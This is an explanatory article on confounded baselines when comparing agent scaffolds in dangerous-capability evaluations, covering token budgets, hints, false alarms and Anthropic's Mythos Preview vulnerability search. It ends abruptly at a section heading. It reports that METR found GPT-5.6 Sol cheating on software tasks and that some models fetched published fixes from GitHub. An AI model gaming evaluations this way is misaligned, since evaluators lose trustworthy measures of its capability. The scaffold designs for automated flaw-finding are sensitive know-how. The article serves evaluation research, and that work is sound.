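# Confounded baselines when comparing agent scaffolds in dangerous capability evaluations

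## Agents, scaffolds and tests of dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would cause serious harm in the wrong hands, such as breaking into a company's network or helping to make a biological weapon. Many of these evaluations test hacking, where success is relatively easy to check. The system tested is usually an agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold. The scaffold, sometimes called a "harness", is the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop.

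Evaluators usually compare an agent's score with a baseline, such as the score of an older scaffold, an older model, or people working without AI. The baseline is confounded if the two sides differ in something besides the thing under study, and that difference, called a confounder, affects the score. For example, perhaps the new agent could use more text per attempt or started with the target's source code. Readers may then credit the scaffold with a gain that came from the confounder.

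### How a model becomes an agent

In a single call, a language model takes in text and produces more text. It processes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens that fit in one call. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless it is included in the new input. The model also cannot open a file or run a program by itself and can only write text that requests these actions.

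The scaffold looks for a request in the model's output, carries it out, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the scaffold as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. The guide also notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model working together.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out what has become the standard agent loop. Its agent answered questions using three tools, which fetched the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, found the next sentence on that page containing a given phrase, and submitted the answer. Suppose the question is when the architect of the Sydney Opera House won the Pritzker Prize. On the first turn, the model writes a thought, that it needs the architect's name, and then an action, a search for the Opera House.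 The scaffold runs the search and adds the opening sentences of the page to the transcript as an observation. Those sentences include Jørn Utzon's name, so on the next turn the model, which now has the question, thought, action and observation in its input, can write a search for him. Hacking tests use much the same loop, with a command line instead of Wikipedia.

Yao and colleagues define the context at step *t* as the whole record so far, *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. They enlarge the set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *A* interacts with the outside world and returns an observation. An action from *L*, called a thought, only lengthens the context for the next step, without affecting the outside world or returning an observation.

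That small change moved scores, though not always upward, and the best-scoring set-up depended on the task. Using one model with its weights frozen, Yao and colleagues got 27.4% with the loop on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several lookups, compared with 25.7% without the thoughts and 29.4% with reasoning but no tools. On Fever, a fact-checking test, the loop scored 60.9% and reasoning without tools scored 56.3%.

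The loop also makes the model process far more text than the transcript contains. Since the model retains nothing between calls, the scaffold resends the growing transcript at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the transcript after *n* turns is 2,000*n* tokens long, but the model has processed 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens of input. After 50 turns, the transcript is 100,000 tokens long and the model has processed about 2.5 million. Doubling the turns roughly quadruples the total processed. A given token budget, the most text an agent may read and write in one attempt, therefore allows far fewer turns if evaluators count all the tokens processed than if they count only the length of the transcript.

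McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, counted all tokens: input, output and the reasoning tokens that newer models generate before an answer. They also used context compaction, the usual way to keep a transcript from outgrowing the context window. Once the running context passed 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest window among their models, the scaffold replaced earlier turns with a summary written by the model. Compaction lets an attempt continue for millions of tokens, but any detail missing from the summary is lost from the context, and the agent may have to find it again.

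### Tasks and scores

Most of the hacking tests use one of two kinds of task. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained exercise in which the agent must find and exploit a weakness to recover a hidden string, the flag. Scoring is simple because the agent either produces the string or doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into levels from technical non-expert to expert.

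A cyber range is a simulated computer network used to test whether an agent can chain many steps together. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Evaluators can give partial credit by counting completed steps. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete all 32. AISI's ranges have since become much harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run.

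A model's output varies from run to run, so the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Evaluators repeat each task, often five or ten times, and report a success rate, which can be defined in more than one way. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that all *k* succeed is *p*^*k*. With *p* at 75% and three attempts, pass@k is 98% and the chance that all three succeed is 42%.

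A comparison between agents has to use the same measure of success for each. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on ten long attack scenarios and solved nine of the ten (90%) at least once. Comparing the 90% with another model's average success rate would badly overstate the gap between them.

Small numbers of attempts also make comparisons unreliable. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and that a later version of the model finished it in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would split nine successes at least this unevenly more than a third of the time.

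A failure is weaker evidence than a success. An agent that takes over a simulated network has shown that it can do so, at least against that network. When an agent fails, the model may lack the skill, the scaffold may have lacked a needed tool, or the attempt may have run out of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, which focused on industrial control systems, but AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Anthropic also warns that, with current models, a success rate of zero over many attempts is usually a sign of a broken task.

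For these reasons, evaluators treat a score as a lower bound on capability. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, and too little of it leaves the score far below the model's actual capability. A score can also overstate capability, because the model may have seen the answers in its training data or cheated. When the research nonprofit METR (2026) measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating. METR found cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold.

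### Who runs the tests, and what hangs on them

AI companies do much of the testing themselves, before and during a release. They also bring in AISI, METR, and security firms such as Irregular. University groups and independent researchers build public benchmarks and study testing methods. Outside testers depend on the companies for access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's scaffold. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account.

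The results can affect how models are developed and released. Leading developers have written policies that promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds, and some laws now refer to such assessments. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework and the first time it had given any model that rating. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, added protections against misuse, and planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities at first.

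OpenAI rated the previous model, GPT-5.6, below Critical, noting that in testing its models could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. This failure supported a decision about safeguards, although such a failure can result from a weak scaffold or a small budget as well as from a lack of capability. In this case later evidence is consistent with the rating, since GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy in AISI's tests, even with its cyber safeguards off.

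### Three comparisons that get run together

A scaffold comparison keeps the model fixed and changes the software around it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks such as web browsing and reading files. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 percentage points after Starace excluded runs hit by a software defect, and 14 points with those runs counted as failures. Although the study was designed to isolate the effect of the scaffold, the simple ReAct agent also had a different set of tools from the other two.

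A more elaborate scaffold does not always help. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the companies' own coding scaffolds with METR's default ones, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and found no advantage for the companies' scaffolds. The tasks and models were different from Starace's, so both findings can be true. Together, they mean that evaluators cannot correct for scaffolding by adding a standard allowance to a score.

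A model comparison runs two or more models in the same scaffold to see which performs better. McFadyen and colleagues did this in their main experiment, giving six models the same ReAct-style scaffold, prompts and budgets, with five attempts per task under each condition. This is a sound way to track progress from one model generation to the next, but it is less clearly a fair way to rank models from different companies, because a scaffold can suit one model better than another. In Starace's data, splitting the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer beat the simple loop on the harder tasks for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that identical conditions do not guarantee that every model performs as well as it can.

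Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without it. Measuring it directly requires human participants, ideally in a randomised trial where one group has the AI system and the other works with whatever was available before. Such trials are slow and expensive, but METR has published lessons from one in biology that its researcher Luca Righetti helped to run.

Most hacking evaluations have no baseline for what an attacker with existing tools and no new model would accomplish. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. This estimate helps in judging the task's difficulty, but it does not measure what such an attacker would accomplish in that time.

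Readers can easily confuse these comparisons. If a paper shows that a new scaffold beats an old one with the same model, the difference may not match the extra danger the new system creates. Attackers might already have had a better scaffold than the paper's baseline, or they might lack the money to run the new one. The scaffold comparison itself may also be flawed.

Suppose a team tests one model on 40 capture-the-flag tasks. In a simple loop with 2 million tokens per attempt, the agent solves 12 tasks (30%). The team then builds a new scaffold in which a planner directs several helpers. With 10 million tokens per attempt, this agent solves 20 tasks (50%). Because the model and tasks are the same, the team attributes the gain of 20 percentage points to the new scaffold. Later, a colleague reruns the old loop with 10 million tokens per attempt, and it solves 18 tasks. With equal token budgets,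 the new scaffold solves only two more tasks than the old loop, a difference small enough that another run might reverse it.

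## What a scaffold comparison estimates, and when it is confounded

The 40-task comparison went wrong because the scaffold and the token budget changed together. To describe this kind of error in general, write an agent's success rate as

*Y*(*m*, *s*, *b*, *i*, *p*)

where *m* is the model, *s* the scaffold and *b* the budget. The letter *i* stands for the information the agent starts with, such as a hint about where a weakness lies, and *p* for its permissions, such as source code, internet access or a login. Because runs vary, *Y* means the expected success rate over repeated attempts on a stated set of tasks.

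Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, use a similar notation that also includes the scorer. They had reason to include it, since their benchmark's original scorer gave fabricated records the same mark as correct ones. A hidden flag is much harder to fake, so *Y* omits the scorer and assumes that both sides of a comparison use the same scorer.

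The scaffold effect is the difference in success when only *s* changes, from an old scaffold *s*₀ to a new one *s*₁:

*Y*(*m*, *s*₁, *b*, *i*, *p*) − *Y*(*m*, *s*₀, *b*, *i*, *p*)

The difference that papers usually publish is closer to this:

*Y*(*m*, *s*₁, *b*₁, *i*₁, *p*₁) − *Y*(*m*, *s*₀, *b*₀, *i*₀, *p*₀)

Even the model may differ if the baseline score comes from an older paper. Some researchers acknowledge that their comparisons are confounded. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) covers 66 pairings of model and scaffold and reports in its limitations section that tools and budgets were unequal, so none of the differences it found can be attributed to a single component.

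### A two-by-two example

Suppose a team runs one model in a plain agent and in a new scaffold, with two budgets each.

| | 2 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 20% | 38% |
| New scaffold | 25% | 45% |

A paper that compares the new scaffold at 10 million tokens with the plain agent at 2 million would report a gap of 25 points. But the scaffold effect is only 5 points at 2 million tokens and 7 at 10 million. Most of the gap comes from the extra tokens, which add 18 points to the plain agent's score and 20 to the new scaffold's.

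The 25-point gap can be split in two ways: 7 points from the scaffold and 18 from the larger token budget, or 5 from the scaffold and 20 from the budget. The splits differ because the extra tokens help the new scaffold 2 points more than they help the plain agent, and there is no basis in the data for crediting those 2 points to the scaffold rather than the budget. The team can report a scaffold effect of 5 to 7 points or, better, all four scores. Readers can't work out either split from the 20% and 45% scores alone.

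Something similar happened with web-browsing agents. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reviews a study by Hajimiri and colleagues that let the plain agent take 15 steps instead of 10 and trimmed the page descriptions it had to read. The advantage of agents with add-on modules then often disappeared. The budgets matched only roughly, but the plain agent still used fewer tokens than the others on most tasks, so the mismatch can hardly explain why it caught up.

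### Which errors inflate the gap and which shrink it

Measured at the new agent's settings, the error in a published gap equals what the plain agent would have gained from those settings:

*Y*(*m*, *s*₀, *b*₁, *i*₁, *p*₁) − *Y*(*m*, *s*₀, *b*₀, *i*₀, *p*₀)

In the example, this is 38 − 20 = 18 points. If the plain agent had run with 10 million tokens and the new scaffold with 2 million, the published gap would have been 25 − 38 = −13 points, and the new scaffold would have looked harmful even though it helps at both budgets.

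The gap between the new scaffold and the old one is inflated if the new one also gets other advantages, such as more tokens, looser permissions, or a hand-picked stretch of code that contains the flaw. If a team spends weeks tuning its own scaffold but runs the old one with default settings, the gap partly reflects the extra tuning. If a team tries four scaffolds and publishes only the best one's lead, some of that lead is probably luck.

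Other errors shrink the gap. A new scaffold may fail because the experimenters connected it badly to the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a case in which one coding scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Easy tasks also shrink the gap. In Starace's data, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 correctly answered every harder question that came with a document using the simple ReAct loop, so no other scaffold could have scored higher on those questions.

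Leaked answers can raise the scores of both scaffolds in a comparison. When Liu and Han first ran their coding tasks with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network. Keeping the runs would probably have narrowed the differences between scaffolds, because an agent that downloads the answer will tend to succeed in any scaffold.

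In a dangerous capability evaluation, overstating the gap between scaffolds makes a new scaffold look more dangerous than it is. Understating the gap may be worse, because evaluators could conclude that scaffolds hardly matter and keep testing models in a scaffold far weaker than one an attacker would build.

### What belongs to the scaffold

Some differences between two agents are not confounders but part of what medical trials call the treatment, the thing whose effect the comparison measures. For example, a scaffold that runs five helpers uses more tokens than a single loop because of how it works. One rule is that a difference is treatment if a user gets it by installing the scaffold, and confounding if the experimenter adds it.

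The rule works well for token use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, while the minimal mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Every user of Claude Code incurs that overhead, so it is part of the treatment. Zhang likewise holds that if the question is whether to deploy an add-on that consumes tokens, the extra computation is part of how the add-on works. But a limit of 10 million tokens for one scaffold and 2 million for the other is not part of the treatment, because the experimenter chose those limits and a user of either scaffold could choose others.

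Some cases mix treatment and confounding. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, Liu and Han found that OpenCode, an open-source coding scaffold, trailed two other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on 445 tasks. In 34 of OpenCode's attempts, a response hit the limit on output length and the attempt ended, nearly always in failure. Claude Code hit its own limit in 52 attempts but prompted the model to continue. The lack of such a prompt is part of OpenCode, so it counts as treatment, but the length limit is a setting. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, OpenCode's successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, though the increase could still be chance (*p* = 0.076). Part of OpenCode's deficit may therefore depend on a limit that another user would set differently.

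The time limits also differed in some runs, where OpenCode had 5,760 seconds per attempt and Claude Code had up to 36,000. This is a confounder by the rule, but giving OpenCode the longer limit changed its total by only one attempt.

A scaffold can also include answers to test tasks. According to work by Kapoor and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, one of the official scaffolds for tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, loads worked examples that overlap with the benchmark's test tasks. The rule as stated would count these examples as part of the treatment because anyone who installs the scaffold gets them, but they would not help a user whose customers have other problems. The rule should also require that the benefit carries over to tasks outside the test.

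It also assumes that the question is about whole packages. *Making trials matter* describes a distinction that the statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch drew for medicine. An explanatory trial tests a specific causal hypothesis, such as whether a drug acts on the body in a certain way. A pragmatic trial helps someone choose between treatments as people would actually use them. A scaffold comparison can be either. If a security team wants to know which of two agents breaks into more test networks, the tools that come with each agent are part of the treatment. If a researcher wants to know whether dividing work between a planner and an actor helps, a better browser in one agent is a confounder, even though every user of that agent gets it.

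With those two amendments, the rule is useful for deciding what to credit to the scaffold, but not for deciding what matters for risk. An attacker can buy tokens too, so an agent that succeeds only with a large budget may still be dangerous.

### Tokens allowed and tokens used

When unequal budgets distort a comparison, correcting for the tokens each agent actually used can remove a real effect of the scaffold. The scaffold partly determines how many tokens the agent uses.

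Suppose two agents can each use up to 5 million tokens per attempt. The plain agent stops after about 1 million tokens on 60% of its attempts and fails all of them. On the other 40%, it works up to the limit and succeeds half the time, so its overall success rate is 20%. The new scaffold makes the agent try another approach instead of stopping, so only 20% of attempts end early. The other 80% run to the limit and again succeed half the time, so the overall success rate is 40%.

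The scaffold doubled the success rate from 20% to 40%, but an analyst who compares only attempts of equal length finds no effect. Both agents succeed in 0% of short attempts and 50% of long ones. The scaffold helped by keeping the agent working longer, so comparing attempts of equal length removes its effect. An equal cap on attempt length preserves the 20-point difference because both agents could work equally long, and the scaffolded agent made more long attempts.

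Sorting runs by something that happened during them can also produce an apparent effect where none exists. Zhang imagines an agent that succeeds on half its runs and has a useless module that switches on in exactly the runs that succeed. When those runs are compared with independent runs that lack the module, the module appears to raise success from 50% to 100%.

Experimenters therefore need to fix the cap before the runs begin. The result then holds for that cap. In the two-by-two example, the scaffold effect is 5 points with a cap of 2 million tokens and 7 points with a cap of 10 million.

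### Starace's study on GAIA

Starace set out to change only the scaffold, and preregistered the design and predictions. The questions came from the GAIA benchmark, 53 from its easiest level and 86 from the next. The three scaffolds were the ReAct loop, a planner-actor-rater design in which the rater can send work back, and a planner-executor design that writes a plan once, then carries it out. Five models were each meant to attempt every question three times in each scaffold, for a total of 6,255 planned runs. Of these, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

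The table below shows scores on the harder level, excluding attempts that a software defect spoiled. The last column compares the two planning scaffolds, with 95% intervals and differences calculated before rounding.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Rater design minus executor design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | +1.3 (−3.5 to +6.6) |
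| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | +3.5 (−4.3 to +11.6) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | +26.2 (+16.8 to +35.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | −10.9 (−18.6 to −3.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | −4.3 (−8.9 to +0.8) |

The 28-point gap for Opus between ReAct and the planner-actor-rater design reflects both the loop and the tools, as Starace acknowledges. ReAct had a web browser that keeps its state between actions, while the planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The figure is useful for choosing between these packages as they stand, but studying the loop requires the last column, where the tools are the same. There the difference for Opus is 1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The tools still may not explain the 28-point gap, because both planning scaffolds also begin with a written plan, and that may be what helped.

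The last column still shows clear scaffold effects in opposite directions, with the rater design far better for Haiku and clearly worse for Gemini. A test over all three scaffolds also rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds affect every model equally (*p* < 0.0001). Starace had predicted smaller effects for more capable models, but Opus had the largest gap on the harder level.

The software defect affected only the Anthropic models, and only in the two planning scaffolds. Counting the spoiled attempts as failures halves Opus's gap on the harder level but widens it from 3 points to 13 on the easier level, where ReAct was Opus's best scaffold under that count. The direction of the bias depended on which scaffold was ahead.

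Excluding the spoiled attempts can also bias the comparison, because it selects runs by something that happened during them. According to Starace, the defect arose in runs where the software had already trimmed earlier steps from the context. Those runs were presumably longer, perhaps because the questions were harder. If so, excluding them would make the planning scaffolds look better than they are. If every spoiled attempt in Opus's best scaffold had succeeded, the gap would be about 31 points. The defect therefore leaves a range of 14 to 31 points for the gap, and the 28-point figure is probably somewhat high.

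The gap is also biased upward. It is the highest of three scores minus the lowest, so it can't be negative, and chance alone will make it positive. GPT-5.5's gap on the harder level is 5.8 points. Judging by the intervals Starace reports for the pairwise differences, three equally good scaffolds would show an average gap of about 4 points. None of the three pairwise differences for GPT-5.5 is distinguishable from zero. The gaps above 20 points are much too large to be due to chance.

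Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, to control costs. Although this setting was the same for every scaffold, it may have favored scaffolds that make the model write a plan, because writing a plan does some of what reasoning mode would have done. Liu and Han found that the effect of such a setting can depend on the scaffold. When they turned off reasoning in one Qwen model, its score fell 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose slightly in the other two scaffolds.

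### How much a plain rerun changes

A difference in score between two scaffolds means little if rerunning the same scaffold changes the score by as much. In a small side experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran three models on 15 retail tasks from tau-bench, once in each of the benchmark's four scaffolds. They changed only the setting that selects the scaffold. GPT-4o completed 10 of the 15 tasks in its best scaffold and 6 in its worst. This drop of 0.267 in average score was the largest in the experiment. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another.

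Zhang and colleagues reran one combination unchanged, and its score rose from 11 tasks to 13. That two-task change from noise is half the largest difference between scaffolds, and no model's best and worst scaffolds differed significantly. The most suggestive result is that tau-bench's version of ReAct came last for all three models. If the scaffolds were equally good and the models' results independent, there would be about a 1 in 16 chance of some scaffold coming last all three times. That is weak evidence of a scaffold effect, and the paper presents its numbers as estimates, without claiming a tested effect.

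Liu and Han did this on a much larger scale, running seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on a standard set of software repairs and repeating runs of every model. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Repeating a run in the same scaffold also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

A single run can mislead even with hundreds of tasks. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 easier tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other on the first run. On the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that a team with only that run would have reported as a scaffold effect. With both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

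These results can be reconciled with Starace's large gaps by looking at what each study compared. Liu and Han used three finished products, while Starace wrote short prompts for two of the three scaffolds, and one of those suited Haiku very badly. Differences between mature scaffolds may be smaller than differences between a good scaffold and a poor one. Research on dangerous capabilities often compares a new, specially built scaffold with a plain loop, so Starace's situation is more relevant. However, neither study involved hacking, so neither measures the size of the effect there.

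### Scaffolds and the price of a result

A scaffold can also make the same result cheaper. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records accuracy and cost for 18 models on a range of agent benchmarks. In the strongest cases, a model reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost when it ran in a scaffold built for the benchmark instead of HAL's general-purpose scaffold. Liu and Han's three products differed much less in cost, from under 10% to about fourfold depending on the model.

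Gundlach and colleagues also concluded that scaffolds explain more of the variation in price-performance than models do. They first predicted accuracy from cost and benchmark alone, which accounted for about 52% of the variation on their transformed scale. They then added the identity of either the model or the scaffold, and adding the scaffold improved the prediction more.

This finding is about accuracy at a given cost, so it does not show that the scaffold matters more than the model. The regression holds cost constant, but cost depends partly on both. Stronger models tend to be more expensive, so the cost term absorbs some of their advantage. It does the same to a scaffold that succeeds by spending more. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, the finding also depends on their general-purpose baseline, and most of the other scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, to which they may be overfitted.

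### One scaffold effect or many

If a scaffold's effect depends on the model, any estimate of that effect must specify the model. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, splits the variation in scores into four parts: the model, the scaffold, the interaction between them, and the variation between repeated runs. The scaffold's part is the difference between its average score across models and the overall average. The interaction is the remaining variation that arises because some scaffolds suit some models better than others.

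An average over models is legitimate, but it depends heavily on which models are included. The five differences in the last column of Starace's table average +3.2 points in favour of the design with a rater. Without Haiku, the average is −2.6. Neither average estimates the rater's effect for Gemini alone.

Other work also finds that changing the scaffold can help one model and hurt another. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared scaffolds associated with particular model families against a common scaffold, Inspect, on 570 cases. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its associated scaffold than in Inspect, while the GLM model scored 6.8 points lower. On Liu and Han's coding tasks, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 with another.

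A significant result for one model and a null result for another do not by themselves show that the effects differ. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules in five scaffolds. Scaffold choice had a significant effect on two of the models and no apparent effect on a third, but the direct test of whether the effects differ gave *p* = 0.07, which is suggestive at most. Starace's direct test is much stronger evidence of an interaction, although it includes the ReAct runs, which used different tools.

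The mix of tasks matters as much as the mix of models. In *Harness or Model?* (2026), one scaffold scored 1.25 points lower overall than another with the same Claude Opus model. It scored 9.0 points lower on repository work, which made up 61 of every 80 tasks, but 23.7 points higher on contest problems. With equal numbers of each, the same data would put it about 7 points ahead.

A single number can therefore be either a scaffold's effect for a named model on named tasks, at a stated budget and with stated information and permissions, or an average over a list of models and tasks that the researcher has to justify. For dangerous capabilities, the best score that any available scaffold gets from the model is often more useful than either. Gundlach and colleagues recommend this score for measuring maximum capability. To predict ordinary performance, they recommend fixing the scaffold to the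 one people will actually use. Taking the best of several scores favours lucky runs, so researchers need to run a fresh set of attempts with the winning scaffold before reporting its score.

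## Search space: how much of the looking is done for the agent

An agent's search space is the set of places and hypotheses it must consider before it can succeed. In a hunt for software flaws, the places are files and functions, and the hypotheses are the kinds of mistake each might contain. Experimenters can narrow the places by giving the agent only the function that contains the flaw, and narrow the hypotheses by hinting at the kind of mistake. In the notation above, either change alters *i*, the information the agent starts with.

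Doing some of the searching for the agent also changes what the test measures. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay et al., 2026) distinguishes detection (judging whether a given piece of code is vulnerable) from localization (working out which code in a repository to judge). An agent that is good at detection can still be of little use on a large codebase, mainly because of false alarms.

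### False alarms in a large codebase

Suppose an operating system has 35,000 source files, and one of them contains a serious flaw. A detector always flags the flawed file but also wrongly flags 1% of clean files. If an experimenter runs it on all the files, it produces about 350 false alarms and one true find. If the experimenter gives it only the flawed file, it scores 100%, and false alarms are impossible.

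More generally, with *N* files, one flaw, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that are correct is about

*d* / (*d* + (*N* − 1)*f*)

When *N* is large, *f* matters most. Cutting *f* from 1% to 0.01% reduces the false alarms from 350 to 3.5, while improving *d* does not reduce them. Showing that a detector has a low *f* takes many clean files. Zero false alarms on 300 of them would only just rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

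A scaffold can add a second check. If each check rejects 90% of false alarms and 10% of true finds, two checks leave 3.5 false alarms and an 81% chance that the real flaw passes both. This assumes the checks' errors are independent, which is optimistic when the same model does both.

A model can realistically lose a tenth of its true finds when it rechecks its own reports. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of model and software on a production codebase and had each model do this. The models kept 3,979 real defects and threw out 455, about 10% of the total, with each defect counted once per run.

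### What a hint is worth

Several benchmarks test the same agent with different amounts of help. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks on web applications and simulated company networks. In the hardest web setting, the agent gets only the application's address. In easier settings, it also learns which pages are vulnerable, and then what type of flaw each one has. With more concrete hints, the score of GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on the web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% on the network tasks.

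Hints had an even larger effect on EVMbench, a test by OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm that uses smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain). According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, hints about a flaw's location raised the rate of successful attacks from 63% to 96%, so most of the original failures came from not knowing where to look. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) quotes the benchmark's conclusion that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck".

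A benchmark's name alone may not show how much help the agent had. In the main task of *CyberGym* (2025), the agent must reproduce a known flaw from a description that includes the flaw's approximate location, type and root cause. At Level 0, the agent gets only the code and is free to find any flaw in it. A model's score on the main task is weak evidence of whether it could have found the flaw unaided.

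Priyanshu and colleagues directly tested how well agents can locate flaws in code, using 500 real flaws from 290 repositories. Each agent got a general description of the type of weakness and commands for reading the code, and had to name the files that the eventual fix changed. They scored each answer by F1, which combines precision (the share of named files that are correct) and recall (the share of correct files that the agent named), where 1 is perfect. The best of 27 models, GPT-5.5, averaged 0.229. On 38% of the tasks, no model named a correct file.

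They then repeated the test on the repaired repositories, where the right answer was to report nothing. GPT-5.5 named a file in 72% of them. Antares-3B, a small model trained for this kind of search, scored 0.223 on the flawed code, close to GPT-5.5, but named a file in 97% of the repaired repositories. Granite-4.0-1B raised no false alarms but also found no flaws. Some of the false alarms may be real flaws, because a repaired repository can contain another flaw of the same type and the scoring counts any report as wrong. Still, the results show that a detection score means little without a matching test on clean code.

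An agent's score depends heavily on the size and layout of the codebase. *Antares* (2026) reports that Antares-3B scored 0.55 on the simplest quarter of repositories and below 0.04 on the most complex quarter. Searching longer did not solve the problem. GPT-5.5's score levelled off at around 30 commands and was lower at 100, apparently because the agent found suspicious places faster than it could rule them out.

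### What Anthropic gave Mythos Preview

A public dispute in April 2026 centred on these distinctions. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected partners, citing the model's hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) described previously unknown flaws that the model had found, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD, both open-source operating systems. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

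Claude started with a running copy of the target program and its source code, which many attackers lack. The prompt was essentially a request to find a vulnerability, with no hint about where or what kind. But the scaffold organised the search. Claude first ranked every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate agents then each focused on a different file, starting with the highest-ranked, and could run the program to test their suspicions. A final agent judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

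Carlini and colleagues also concentrated on memory errors, partly because an automatic tool can confirm them. They had earlier sent the makers of Firefox 112 reports based on work by Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them described real flaws. A check this good would remove nearly all the 350 false alarms in the example above, but only for the kinds of flaw it covers.

The agent that found the FreeBSD flaw had one file to focus on rather than a whole operating system. But the scaffold had no information about which file contained a flaw, and it went through hundreds of files before it produced a working attack.

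### The price of a search and the price of its best run

The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

If a run costs *c* and finds the flaw with probability *q*, the expected cost of finding it is *c*/*q*. A thousand runs for $20,000 with one success gives a *c* of $20 and an estimated *q* of 0.001, so the estimated expected cost is $20,000. With only one success, the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

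The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 in total, the average cost was about $500 each. That average matters to a defender who wants to fix as many flaws as possible, or to an attacker who can use any of them. For someone who needs a flaw as serious as the best one, the relevant cost is closer to $20,000. The $50 figure is the cost of repeating the successful run for someone who already knows which one it was.

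### AISLE's test on isolated functions

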